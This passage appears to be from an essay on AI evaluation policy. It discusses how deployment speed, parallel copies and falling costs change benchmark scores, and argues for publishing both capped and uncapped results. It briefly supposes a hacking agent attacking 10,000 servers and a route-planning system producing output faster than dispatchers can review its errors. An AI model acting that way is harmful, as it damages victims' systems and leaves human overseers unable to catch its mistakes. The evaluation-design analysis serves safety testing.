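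AI companies could fairly object that speed depends partly on how a model is deployed. The same model answers faster on better servers, and the customer decides how many copies to run and who has to approve their work. A system card, the document that a company publishes about a new model, can't cover every possible deployment.

Speed also depends partly on the model, because one model may need five times as many steps and tokens as another for the same task. The company can report its model's step and token counts, along with results from the fastest setup it sells or uses. Customers would then repeat the live test and the review test with their own servers and staff. No company controls the setup for models that anyone can download, so evaluators have to consider the fastest hardware a determined user could get.

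The results also go out of date. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the cost halves every three months or so, and a budget that pays for ten copies of a system today would pay for 130 in a year. Lower costs don't necessarily bring faster responses, but they let a system produce more even if each copy is no quicker.

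Evaluators can anticipate some of this by slowing or pausing the environment, which simulates a faster agent. System B scores 55 live and 80 paused, so faster servers could eventually add up to 25 points with no change to the model. The system could also propose far more routes an hour, leaving the dispatchers, who already can't recognise its errors, no time to look for them. Testing a few speeds in between would be wise, because Pan and colleagues found that individual scores did not always fall as the clock sped up.

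### Why uncapped results matter too

Limiting an AI to human speed in an evaluation can hide a danger. An esports tournament can enforce equal conditions, and Canaan and colleagues cite an article noting that players have been disqualified for using a mouse programmed to perform illegal sequences of actions. There is no comparable way to enforce a speed limit on criminals' software. A hacking agent held to a human's pace might look no more dangerous than a competent human hacker, but without the limit it could try the same trick on 10,000 servers before the first victim had installed a fix.

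Estimates of how much harm a system could do should therefore rest on uncapped results. Publishing both capped and uncapped results also makes it harder for a company to report only the more flattering figure. A seller of trading software might prefer the uncapped score, while a company that wants to show its model is safe might prefer the capped one.

Testing all 96 combinations of four clock settings, six action rates and four numbers of copies would be expensive, requiring about 96,000 runs at METR's scale. Changing one factor at a time from a standard setup reduces that to 12 combinations but would miss cases in which the factors reinforce each other, so a 13th with every limit removed is worth adding. Most of the 13 could use a small sample of tasks. The review test needs hundreds of hours of people's time, so it makes most sense for systems whose mistakes are irreversible.
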